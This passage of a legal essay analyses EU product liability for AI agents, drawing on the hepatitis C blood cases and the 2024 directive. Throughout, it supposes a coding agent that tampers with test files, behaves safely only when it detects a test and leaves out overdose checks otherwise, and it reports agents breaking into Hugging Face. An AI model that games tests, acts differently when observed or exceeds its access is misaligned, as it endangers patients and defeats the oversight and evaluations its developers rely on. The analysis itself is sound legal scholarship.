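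Industry objected that nobody could insure cheaply against the unforeseeable. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed an exemption for makers who could prove that a product's danger was undetectable when they sold it. The European Commission's *Amendment of the Proposal for a Council Directive* (1979) nevertheless kept liability for unknown risks. Jebb (1983), in *The EEC's Proposed Directive on Products Liability*, described the amended draft as stricter than the law American courts applied. In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1980), a British minister welcomed the reform in principle but said industry was anxious about competitiveness and introducing new products.

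In 1980 the American Chamber of Commerce in Belgium proposed adding language on "unavoidably unsafe but useful products" and pointed the drafters to comment k. This was closer to what an AI developer would want. The drafters did not add the language, and a European employers' group also failed to persuade them that meeting generally accepted standards should count as initial evidence that a product was not defective.

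The compromise became Article 7(e) of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). Under it, a maker is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". Article 15 let each country leave this defense out of its own law and hold makers liable even for undiscovered risks. Luxembourg and Finland did so.

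### Discovering a defect and curing it

The defense in Article 7(e) depends on whether the defect could be discovered, so a maker that has found a danger cannot rely on it merely because nobody knows how to remove the danger. The article refers to "technical knowledge" only as a means of discovering the defect, so the phrase does not bring in the American question of what engineers could build. The wording alone suggests that the defense is weak for a developer that has measured a tampering rate and has no cure.

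"The defect" could still mean either a flaw that a type of product is known to have or the flaw in the particular item that hurt someone. Under the second reading, a developer could admit that its agent tampers with tests and still argue that nobody could have discovered the tampering in the run that caused the harm.

The developer can also argue that the product was not defective, since the defense matters only if the injured person has proved a defect. Under Article 6, a product is defective when it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking all circumstances into account, including how the maker presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and when it went into circulation. A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible. European judges have had to decide whether Article 6 allows that argument.

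### Whose knowledge counts

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 worded the defense more leniently. A maker could escape liability if a producer of similar products could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took Britain to court because it thought this turned strict liability back into negligence, since a maker might succeed by showing that it had taken the usual precautions in its industry.

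The European Court of Justice set out how Article 7(e) works in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The test is objective, so neither a maker's own ignorance nor the practice of its industry excuses it. The maker must prove that even the most advanced knowledge in any sector could not have revealed the defect. But that knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation.

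Britain still won because no British court had yet misread the Act, and the Act required judges to interpret it in line with the directive.

Advocate General Tesauro, who gave the judges a nonbinding opinion before they decided, illustrated the accessibility requirement by contrasting an American university study in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never left the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the Manchurian work. But in his view, a risk was no longer unforeseeable once a single scientist had published an opinion that the product might be dangerous, even if everyone else disagreed.

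For AI, one published evaluation of a new kind of cheating could therefore end the defense for every developer whose model has the same defect. The Manchurian exception has also shrunk because machine translation, as Izquierdo Grau points out, makes it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research.

Unpublished research kept inside a company's laboratory, which the English judge in the blood case suggested, is a better modern example of inaccessible knowledge. AI companies hold plenty of such research. Suppose one developer privately discovers that its models tamper with tests, and a rival with the same problem has not looked. The rival could say that it had no access to the finding. But if the discovery required only setting some tasks and comparing the test files before and after, the rival could have made it too, and the defense fails. The defense would have a better chance if the discovery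 depended on a secret method.

The developer that made the discovery might also try to use the exception, arguing that other scientists had no access to its files. Allowing this would be perverse, and the wording of Article 7(e) weighs against it. A developer that found a defect using what it knew can hardly prove that the state of knowledge did not enable anyone to find it.

### The blood that nobody could test

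The High Court of Justice gave the fullest judgment on undetectable instances of a known risk in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1, 1988, when the British Act took effect. Most had received the blood during surgery, after childbirth or as treatment for a blood disorder. The claimants did not accuse the blood service of negligence.

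Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. They learned to screen for hepatitis B in the early 1970s, but patients kept falling ill, and by 1975 researchers recognized that another agent was responsible. They called the disease "non-A, non-B hepatitis" because they did not know what caused it. It was thought to affect 1% to 3% of donated blood in Britain.

The knowledge and the means of acting on it arrived years apart:

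- In September 1986 the United States began using two "surrogate" tests, which looked for indirect signs such as raised levels of a liver enzyme. Britain did not adopt them.
- In May 1988 the American company Chiron announced that it had identified the virus.
- In April 1989 another company, Ortho, disclosed the details of the first screening test. It had no license to export the test until the end of November.
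- In January 1991 British ministers approved screening, and on September 1 of that year it began throughout England and Wales. The problem then all but disappeared.

For more than a year of the period covered by the claims, nobody had a test for the virus. A single transfusion can use blood from several donors. If each unit independently carried a 1% risk of infection, a patient who received ten units had about a 10% chance of getting at least one infected unit (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). At a 3% risk per unit, the chance was about 26%.

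Both sides agreed that the general risk was known throughout. The blood service argued that the inquiry had a second stage: whether any accessible knowledge would have let it find the virus in the particular bag. For much of the period, it said, none would have. It pointed out that the neighboring Article 7(b), which frees a maker from liability if its product became defective only after leaving its hands, plainly uses "defect" to mean a flaw in a particular item.

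Mr. Justice Burton did not think the wording settled the matter, so he considered the directive's purpose. He held that "the defect" in Article 7(e) refers to a type of defect. Once accessible information reveals that a product sometimes has that defect, a producer that keeps supplying it does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are affected. The defense was meant to protect innovators from unknown risks, and the blood service wanted it to cover a risk it already knew about.

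A dangerous item that differs from the rest of a product line can therefore qualify for the defense only while the problem is undiscovered. In Burton's words, such products "may qualify once". The first patients to suffer from a new blood-borne disease might get nothing under the directive, but later patients would have a claim.

Burton also dealt with the one passage in the Advocate General's opinion that seemed to make feasibility relevant. Tesauro had written, in the English translation, that a maker cannot rely on its rivals' failure to take measures against a defect "if such measures are capable of being adopted", which might imply that a maker could escape liability when no measures existed. Burton looked at the Italian original, found a subjunctive, and concluded that Tesauro had meant "even if there were any such measures". He relied more heavily on another paragraph, in which Tesauro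 wrote that a producer must bear foreseeable risks and can protect itself either by preventing them or by buying insurance. A producer can still buy insurance against a risk it cannot prevent.

The European Commission's 1976 memorandum also supports this reading. The Commission rejected a milder law that would presume a maker careless until it proved otherwise, because in most cases of injury no precaution could have detected the defect, and the maker could prove that it had taken every precaution. The Commission therefore saw defects that careful inspection misses as the ordinary reason for strict liability, and development risks as a separate and much rarer problem. The memorandum was an early draft, and Burton warned against relying on early drafts, but the final directive kept the basic idea of liability without fault. Reading Article 7(e) to excuse every undetectable defect would defeat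 much of that idea's purpose.

By March 1, 1988, nobody had identified the hepatitis C virus, and doctors knew of the danger only from its effects. The parties nonetheless treated the risk as known. An AI developer that can measure test tampering but cannot explain what in the model produces it is in much the same situation. Its lack of an explanation would not make the risk undiscovered.

### Why the judge ignored impossibility

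The blood service had also argued that its blood was not defective. It said the public could legitimately expect it to take every available precaution, but not to supply perfectly clean blood when no test existed. It also said a court should weigh a product's benefits and how hard it was to make safer when deciding how safe the product ought to be.

Burton rejected this too. He reasoned that patients may assume that there are tests, but they expect safe blood, and he would not accept that they were entitled to expect only "a form of Russian roulette". He saw no basis for reducing what they were entitled to expect because of a technical difficulty that nobody had told them about. Doctors knew of the risk but did not mention it unless patients asked, which they very rarely did.

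His other arguments concerned the structure of the directive. If impossibility could prevent a finding of defect, a country that had abolished the Article 7(e) defense for unknown risks would still have a broader defense for known ones. Worse, the injured person would have to overcome it, because claimants must prove the defect. His logic seems right, since the drafters would have had little reason to fight for years over a narrow exception for undiscoverable dangers if makers could already escape liability for dangers they knew about.

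The trial provided a more practical argument. Burton had listened to about twenty days of evidence on whether the blood service should have introduced testing earlier. The lawyers avoided the word "negligence", but he could hardly distinguish the exercise from a negligence trial, which the directive was supposed to spare injured people.

He therefore held that whether the product was defective did not depend on whether the danger was avoidable, how costly or difficult the precautions would have been, or how useful the product was to society. Usefulness could matter only in deciding whether a fully informed public did and should accept the risk. It also did not help the blood service that, unlike a software company, it had a legal duty to supply hospitals and could not withdraw its product.

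Known dangers are not always defects under this approach. A knife cuts people and alcohol damages their health, but the public knows and accepts this. Drug side effects can likewise be acceptable if patients know about them. The blood service failed because it had given no warnings and the medical profession had kept its knowledge largely to itself. Even a warning might not have been enough, since the directive prevents makers from contracting out of liability.

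The government decided not to seek leave to appeal. A minister explained that an appeal could have clarified the future liability of health service bodies but would have subjected the claimants to more uncertainty (Hansard, 2001). As a result, no higher court in that case reviewed the most detailed English interpretation of the defense.

### An exploding bottle in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result on May 9, 1995. A bottle of mineral water had exploded because of a very fine crack in the glass, injuring someone. According to the English judgment, the bottling plant used the latest technology and carried out seven different inspections, none of which found the crack.

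The German judges ruled against the bottler because consumers expect a bottle to have no damage that could make it explode, even if such damage is technically impossible to detect. The judges also rejected the development-risks defense, because people had long known that reusable bottles of carbonated drinks could explode, and an unavoidable production flaw was not a development risk.

Many readers took the decision to mean that the defense never applies to manufacturing defects. Burton disagreed. He thought a manufacturing problem that nobody had ever encountered could be a development risk, so what mattered was whether the danger was known. On the broad reading of the German case, the coding agent's developer would lose the defense if the tampering counted as a manufacturing defect. Whether it does is uncertain for a model that is identical in every copy, as Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan's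 disagreement shows. On Burton's reading, the classification does not matter, because the developer had already measured the danger.

### Courts that accepted the defense

On February 3, 1999, a court in Amsterdam sided with the blood service, the Sanquin foundation. A patient had received HIV-infected blood from a donor who had caught the virus too recently for the standard screening test to detect it. Sanquin had followed the relevant guidelines and estimated the risk at one in a million.

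The Dutch judges agreed with the patient that the blood was defective, because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV and the tiny remaining risk was not general knowledge. But they accepted the development-risks defense. A more sensitive test existed, but in their view using it for screening was not yet practically possible, so nobody could have expected the foundation to do so.

Under the Dutch decision, unlike the English one, a supplier whose blood disappoints legitimate expectations can therefore still escape liability if it had no usable way to find the infected donation. Burton thought the Dutch judges had wrongly brought expectations into the defense, and he could not tell whether anyone had argued before them that a known general risk rules the defense out.

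An Australian appeal court accepted a similar defense in August 2000, in a case about oysters contaminated with hepatitis A. The sellers knew that oysters sometimes carried the virus but had no way of finding it in the particular oysters they sold. The Australian statute refers to the discovery of "that defect", meaning the one alleged to have caused the loss. This wording fits the sellers' argument better than the European text does.

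Jane Stapleton was the scholar most favorable to the blood service. In a book that the High Court of Justice discusses at length, she argued that the directive rarely imposes more than negligence liability in practice, and that the defense seems to protect suppliers from liability even for well-known risks such as hepatitis in donated blood. Several other academics thought that the defense did not cover known risks. One of them, Christopher Newdick, argued that it should not become an excuse for quality-control problems.

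The Dutch result has some merit because, as in the AI developer's argument about deterrence, liability could not have prevented an infection that no supplier could have found. But the directive is also meant to provide compensation, and the argument is incomplete even as an account of deterrence. A supplier that has to pay for undetectable infections has more reason to develop a better test quickly than one that escapes liability until a usable test exists.

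### Risk and benefit return

English judges have since reconsidered what makes a product defective in two cases about artificial hips made by DePuy. In *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), the metal stem of a hip broke about three years after surgery. Mr. Justice Hickinbottom found no defect. He thought that safety is relative, that a medical product's risks must be considered alongside its benefits, and that in an appropriate case a judge may consider how easily the maker could have reduced the risk. He also found Burton's distinction between standard and nonstandard products unhelpful, and he gave weight to the maker's warning to surgeons about fractures.

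*Gee v DePuy International* (2018) concerned artificial hips with a metal ball that moved against a metal socket, shedding tiny particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. More than 300 people sued. Mrs. Justice Andrews agreed that risk, benefit and avoidability could be relevant. All hips of this type shed metal, and she did not accept that this was itself the defect. The claimants had to show that the product was abnormally risky compared with the conventional hips it was meant to replace, and their statistics did not prove it.

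High Court judges do not bind one another, so Hickinbottom and Andrews were free to depart from Burton. Their approach is easier to defend for hips than for blood. Every artificial hip will wear out or fail if the patient lives long enough, and a design that improves one feature may worsen another. It is hard to say how much safety people are entitled to expect from such a product without considering its benefits. Burton himself conceded that standard products would be more complicated than infected blood.

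The two decisions make it easier to argue impossibility under European law, but only when a court is deciding whether a product was defective. Neither outcome depended on Article 7(e), so neither decision gave makers a new way to bring a known danger within the development-risks defense.

### Two percent of tasks, and no way to tell which

Suppose the clinic's patient sues the developer under the 1985 directive and the agent counts as a product. Whether software counted as a product was debated until the EU's 2024 directive, which also reworded the defense.

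The developer's 2% tampering rate happens to fall in the middle of the range for infected blood. The comparison exaggerates the agent's danger, because most tampering injures nobody, but it is fair for legal purposes, because neither the developer nor the blood service could tell where the known danger would occur. Under Burton's reading of Article 7(e), the known 2% rate is enough to defeat the development-risks defense, whether or not anyone could have caught the altered tests.

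The developer would then have to argue that the agent was not defective, and here it has a point the blood service lacked. An infected bag was physically different from a clean one, and Burton dismissed as "very philosophical" the suggestion that all bags were equally defective because each carried the risk. Every customer of the coding agent, by contrast, receives the same model, so a court might treat the agent as a standard product, one that is as its maker intended, and compare it with other agents on the market. If they all tampered at about the same rate, the comparison would help the developer.

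Under Burton's approach, the developer still could not defend itself by arguing that nobody could have done better. The main questions would be how safe the agent was in its foreseeable use and whether the public knew of the danger and accepted it. Developers publish their measurements in system cards that specialists read, much as hepatitis researchers published theirs in medical journals. Burton held that knowledge confined to doctors was irrelevant to what patients could expect. The clinic's patient has probably never seen a system card, and would not accept the risk that an AI may rewrite the tests on a dose calculator just by knowing vaguely that AI makes mistakes.

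Under the Dutch approach, the developer could use the defense if it proved that nobody could have detected the tampering in this run. The developer could not prove this in the clinic's case, because comparing the test files would have exposed the edit. Its defense would be stronger if the agent had instead written a calculator that recognized the test cases.

Even then, the developer would have to prove more than that its own monitor failed. Suppose the agent cheats on 200 of 10,000 hard tasks set by customers, and the developer's monitor catches 160 and misses 40. If the best method described in accessible research would have caught those 160 and 30 more, only ten cases were undetectable. The developer could plead the Dutch version of the defense in those ten. For the other 30, it would have to argue, as Sanquin did about the newer HIV test, that the better method was not yet practical to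 use. Under Burton's reading, it would have no development-risks defense in any of the 40.

The DePuy cases would help the developer by letting the judge consider the agent's usefulness and the lack of a cure. They could also hurt it by letting the judge consider how easily it could have reduced the danger, because the patient can then point out that the developer could have made the test files read-only. Burton made avoidability irrelevant for both sides, so a patient relying on his approach doesn't need to prove that a safer agent was possible and gains nothing by proving it.

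*Gee* also raises the question of what to compare the agent with. The hips in that case had to match the conventional products they would replace. A 2% rate of test tampering may be normal if the agent replaces other coding agents, but deliberate tampering looks abnormal if it replaces a human programmer, since METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks. Human programmers also make honest mistakes, some of which cause overdoses, and a fair comparison would have to count those too. The developer might win that comparison if it could show that clinics using the agent had fewer wrong doses overall. However, its 2% figure covers only tampering, so it would need to have measured injuries or dosing errors as well.

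## The European directive that covers AI software from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive behind the blood cases for products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026. The old directive still governs products that reached the market before that date. (Neither directive seems to cover a product released on December 9.) The new directive keeps strict liability and the development-risks defense. But a developer that can still update a model it hosts may now lose the defense if, after release, researchers learn how to find a previously undetectable danger.

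### Who is liable for an AI system

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13 adds that this covers AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. Recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, guide judges but do not create rules by themselves. OpenAI's argument in American litigation that ChatGPT cannot be a product would not help the company under the directive.

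Recital 13 excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", so the coding agent's developer might argue that the agent supplied only source code. This argument looks weak because the patient's complaint is about the agent, which is an AI system, and because the clinic ran the code rather than just reading it.

A company that puts its own brand on an agent counts as the manufacturer even if it bought the underlying model from someone else. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) highlights this rule for firms that sell agents. The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions it received. For example, if a software firm bought the model and let it edit test files, the developer would blame the firm's design. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim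 the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU.

The clinic may itself count as the calculator's manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The patient could then sue the clinic too, but this would not reduce what the developer owes. Blaming the programmer would not help the developer either, though it might in America. Under Article 13, only fault by the patient, or by someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the developer's liability to the patient.

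### Defects and warnings

Under Article 7, a product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it is now also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Judges must now consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Recital 32 explains that people legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behavior, and that a maker whose product can develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

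The list does not mention whether the maker could have avoided the danger. The list is open-ended, so a developer can still ask a court to consider this, as English judges did in the artificial-hip cases, but the directive does not require the court to do so.

A competitor's safer model helps the patient less than it might in America, because under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better product or update exists or arrives later. A competitor's lower rate of test tampering could support the patient's case but could not prove it alone.

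The directive is strictest about warnings. Under recital 31, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Under comment k, by contrast, publishing the 2% figure would give the developer much of what it needs for a defense.

Warnings still have some effect in Europe because they are part of how a maker presents its product. But the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not of specialists who read system cards. The developer would also gain little from a contract term banning medical software if it could foresee that clinics would ignore the ban, because foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable. Technically blocking medical projects would help more because it would change the product itself.

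### How a developer can lose the defense after release

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risks defense but extends the period over which the state of knowledge is judged. Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge at the moment of release counted. The new directive adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else, so a hosted model normally stays under its developer's control until the developer retires it.

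Because of the word "or", a developer could argue that it has to prove only one of the two alternatives and may choose the release date. That reading would make the addition nearly pointless, because knowledge usually grows and no developer would choose the later, harder test. Recital 52 also refers only to the period of control. The better view is that the developer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time during that period.

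In an invented example, a developer releases a hosted coding agent in January 2027. The agent leaves out overdose checks when it infers that nobody will review its code, but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test. No method accessible at release can reveal this behavior. The table assumes that each patient has proved a defect and lives in a country that allows the defense.

| Date | Event | Could anyone have discovered the defect? | Defense |
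|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The developer releases the agent | No | Available |
| March 2027 | An overdose injures patient A | No | Available |
| June 2027 | University researchers publish a test that exposes the tendency | Yes | Lost for later injuries |
| September 2027 | An overdose injures patient B; the developer has not run the new test | Yes | Not available |
| December 2027 | An overdose injures patient C, whose clinic runs its own copy, which the developer has been unable to update since May | Not while the developer had control | Available |

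Patient B's case shows how strict the rule is. The developer does not know of the tendency in September, but anyone could have found it by running the published test. The directive gives no grace period for running the test or building a fix, so a cautious developer would restrict the agent while investigating.

Patient A's case is less certain than the table suggests. Suppose it comes to trial in 2028, while the developer still hosts the agent. The directive does not expressly exclude knowledge that emerges after the injury, so A could argue that the defect became discoverable while the developer controlled the agent. A cutoff at the injury would make more sense, because the reason for considering knowledge that emerges after release is that the maker can still act on it.

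Patient C's case shows that developers have an awkward incentive to give up the ability to update their software, because the defense then depends on what was known when they gave it up. Releasing a model for anyone to download could have this effect, although it also makes later dangers harder to correct. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable.

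In the original dose-calculator case, the developer would lack the development-risks defense from the first day, because test tampering was discoverable well before December 2026.

Article 11(2) limits another defense. A maker can ordinarily avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If an update raised the agent's tampering rate from 2% to 6%, the developer could not avoid liability by showing that the version it first released was safer. Article 11(2) does not remove the development-risks defense, however, so the developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the fault that the update introduced.

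According to Recital 51, the directive imposes no duty to provide updates. In practice, the developer can either supply a necessary update or pay for the harm. For the clinic's calculator, an update that locked the test files would have been enough.

Updates also affect which directive applies. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless the developer later modifies it substantially, which makes it a new product in law. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. An update that turned a chatbot into an agent with access to a customer's files would probably qualify, unless the developer had planned for it, but one that only made tampering more common might not.

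### Whether unpredictability is a known risk

Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 draft of the directive, argues that a developer cannot use AI's unpredictability to show that nobody could have discovered a particular defect. A self-driving car bases its decisions on data from its own driving and from the rest of its fleet, which makes them more predictable than they look. The remaining unpredictability is inherent in every product that contains AI, so the maker cannot call it an unknown risk. It also doesn't matter whether the car's decision was reasonable, because the defense concerns only whether anyone could have recognized the defect.

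Izquierdo Grau also thinks that a maker cannot use the defense while it controls a product and can update it, and expects the defense to remain mainly a rule for medicines and food. The directive's final text still allows the defense during the period of control, but makes it harder to establish because its conditions must be met throughout that period.

Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas take the opposite view in a passage that Izquierdo Grau quotes. Although the defense has very high requirements, they expect it to play "a key role" for automated vehicles, especially where learning algorithms prove inadequate. They would weigh the seriousness and probability of the danger against the product's benefits and the cost of a safer design.

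Izquierdo Grau answers that this confuses the defense with the question of whether the algorithm was defective. That seems right on the wording of Article 11, because the cost of a safer design doesn't affect whether anyone could discover a defect. But Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas are still right that a learning system may develop a specific fault that nobody knew how to look for.

The comparison with medicines also exposes a weakness in Izquierdo Grau's argument. Every drug company knows that a new drug may have undiscovered side effects. If this general awareness were enough to defeat the defense, drug companies could not use it either, yet Izquierdo Grau would keep it for them.

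The outcome therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes the danger. In the timeline, "AI is unpredictable" is too broad, and "this agent leaves out overdose checks when it expects no review" may be too narrow. A description between these two is that some models behave better when they recognize a test, which outside testers had already reported by November 2026. The English judge in the blood case asked whether the type of defect was known. A court that followed that approach could treat this tendency as the relevant type and reject the defense even for patient A.

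Recital 32's statement about unexpected behavior gives Izquierdo Grau's argument some support. But that recital explains how to decide whether a product is defective, while recital 52 describes the defense and makes no exception for AI. The argument works best against a developer that offers unpredictability itself as the excuse. A developer could still use the defense by proving that no accessible method would have exposed the specific kind of failure.

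### Knowledge held inside laboratories

Recital 52 keeps the European Court of Justice's standard of the most advanced accessible knowledge. That standard developed when researchers commonly published in journals. Ramakrishnan points out that in AI, an extraordinary share of the expertise, information and technology is inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Many leading independent testers used to work at those companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models.

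Article 11 refers to whether the defect *could be* discovered, which suggests that "accessible" knowledge is not limited to what outsiders had already learned. A developer has its model's training records even if outsiders don't. If a published method would have revealed the defect when applied to those records, the necessary knowledge was accessible even though the records were private. If only what outsiders had learned counted, a developer could protect its defense by denying them access to its model.

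As under the 1985 directive, a secret method is harder to classify because the laboratory that invented it can use it but a rival cannot. Two developers whose products have the same defect could therefore get different results under a test that is meant to be objective.

Information can also circulate without becoming public, as when laboratories exchange findings confidentially or employees take general expertise to new jobs. A court would probably treat shared findings as accessible to the companies that received them, which gives a developer a small legal reason not to take part in such exchanges.

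The burden of proof helps the patient because the developer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. It would be odd to let the developer succeed without explaining what its own researchers knew. The patient may still struggle to challenge that explanation. Ramakrishnan, writing about American litigation, notes that injured people may have trouble finding competent experts willing to testify against the industry.

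### The incentive not to test

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage testing, because a test that finds a danger helps an injured person prove what caused the harm. It also shows that the company knew about the danger, which in America can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability only partly solves this problem, because evidence of causation helps claimants under any rule. It may even discourage testing further, since a developer under strict liability gains nothing in court by proving that it was careful.

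Part of this objection is weaker in Europe. The directive provides for compensation, not punishment, so a developer's knowledge should not by itself increase what it owes under the directive. Because the standard is objective, a developer also cannot qualify for the defense by refusing to run a test that others already know how to run.

That standard does much less to encourage new tests. In the timeline, the developer would have been legally safest if its own researchers had never invented the method. If they had published it in February 2027, the developer would have lost the defense before patient A's injury. If they had kept it secret, the developer should still lose the defense, because its own staff could have found the defect, although patient A would have to learn that the method existed.

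Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from existing data. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must take account of trade secrets. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a law firm's analysis from February 2026, expects disputes over algorithms and training data, and warns that explaining this material to judges will be slow and expensive. Article 9 covers only evidence at the developer's disposal, so a court cannot use it to obtain the results of a study that nobody carried out. On its own, the article might give developers more reason to keep few records.

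Article 10, by contrast, helps the patient. A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but will find that hard without test results.

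To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agent causes ten injuries a year, each worth €1 million in compensation, and patients win 40% of their cases. A safety study would cost €1 million and raise the patients' success rate to 80%. It might also identify a precaution, assumed to be free, that would prevent six of the ten injuries.

| Developer's yearly cost | No study | Study identifies the precaution | Study identifies no precaution |
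|---|---|---|---|
| Without the presumptions, patients win 40% of unstudied cases | €4.0 million | €4.2 million | €9.0 million |
| With the presumptions, patients win 70% of unstudied cases | €7.0 million | €4.2 million | €9.0 million |

Without the presumptions, the developer saves €200,000 by skipping the study, even though the study would prevent six injuries. With the presumptions, doing the study saves the developer €2.8 million if it leads to the precaution. If it doesn't, the developer still does better by skipping the study, unless claimants would win more than 90% of cases where no study was done.

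The presumptions are therefore a good answer to Ramakrishnan for dangers a developer can reduce, but a poor one for dangers it can only document. Fewer dangers are of the second kind than it seems, because a developer that cannot remove a tendency can often measure it and use the results to decide which jobs to block or monitor. The presumptions also don't help a patient who never suspects that an AI agent was involved.

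Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate harm or to employ independent evaluators, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and proposes regulation that requires developers to investigate and lets outsiders check their work. The AI Act, Europe's law on AI safety and transparency, provides part of such a system. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, explains in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. According to Bird & Bird, breaking the AI Act's safety requirements can also trigger the presumption of a defect, which gives developers another reason to comply.

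### Losses outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for the kinds of harm listed in Article 6. These are death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

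The clinic's patient could recover medical expenses and lost income, as well as compensation for pain to the extent national law allows. The developer could not limit this liability by contract, and national law cannot cap it. The patient would normally have three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

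The clinic could not recover the cost of replacing the calculator or the income it lost during the replacement. It also could not claim for its records if the agent had deleted them. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would not change this, because it covers harm to people and not lost money.

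These limits matter for reward hacking, which often wastes money without injuring anyone. A business whose agent falsely reports that a program works must rely on its contract or on national fault-based law. Under fault-based law, the claimant usually has to show carelessness, so the developer's argument that nobody could have done better is stronger.

### National exceptions

Article 18 still lets countries exclude the defense. They may keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product, if the exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest such as health or security. A country that proposes a new exclusion must wait up to six months for the Commission's nonbinding opinion.

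Under the old directive, Luxembourg and Finland excluded the defense for all products, and some other countries excluded it only for certain kinds. Izquierdo Grau reports that Spain excluded it for medicines and food, and that France and Germany did so for blood products and pharmaceuticals. None of these product-specific exclusions would cover a coding agent. A country could now create one for AI, but Izquierdo Grau warned that leaving the choice to each state could lead them to treat the same technology unequally. An exclusion would help patient A in the timeline but would make little difference to someone injured by a tendency the developer had already measured.

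All 27 member states must also write the directive into national law by December 9. They have until the same day to give notice that they are keeping existing exclusions, so the list of countries doing so is not yet final. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person there will generally have to rely on its existing law, which courts interpret as far as possible in line with the directive.

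### The argument over a separate AI liability law

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, and withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the withdrawal in a debate on October 22, 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance" among national governments and saw no prospect of agreement soon. Síkela said the AI Act and the revised product liability rules already cover some of the same issues.

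Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and wanted the proposal reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes, and said nobody would excuse that maker for being innovative. Arba Kokalari of the Swedish center-right replied that Europe already had a full rulebook and that its developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. The split did not follow party lines exactly, since Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections with mandatory testing before release, and liability requirements.

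The new directive already treats an AI agent that physically injures someone much like a phone charger that does so, which weakens the charger comparison. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, complained more precisely that the Act's fines punish companies but do not compensate victims, and that people with claims outside product liability still have to prove fault and causation. Bird & Bird confirms that national law still governs fault-based claims.

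Recent accidents during testing exposed another gap. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Van Sparrentak wants a law that covers AI testing and development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In the interview with Jahangir, Uuk says several members of the Parliament worry that the public and European businesses aren't fully protected when AI companies run experiments.

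The product liability directive would rarely help in such cases. A developer is not liable if it proves that it has not put the model on the EU market, as when it is still testing the model in America. The victims are often businesses, which cannot claim, and their losses are mostly professional data and money, which the directive does not cover. A new law could cover these losses. But if it required proof of fault, developers could again argue that no known method would have prevented the model's behavior, and claimants would have to respond that the developer should have run the test without an internet connection.

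## A diet drug and an airbag: when to warn, restrict or not release

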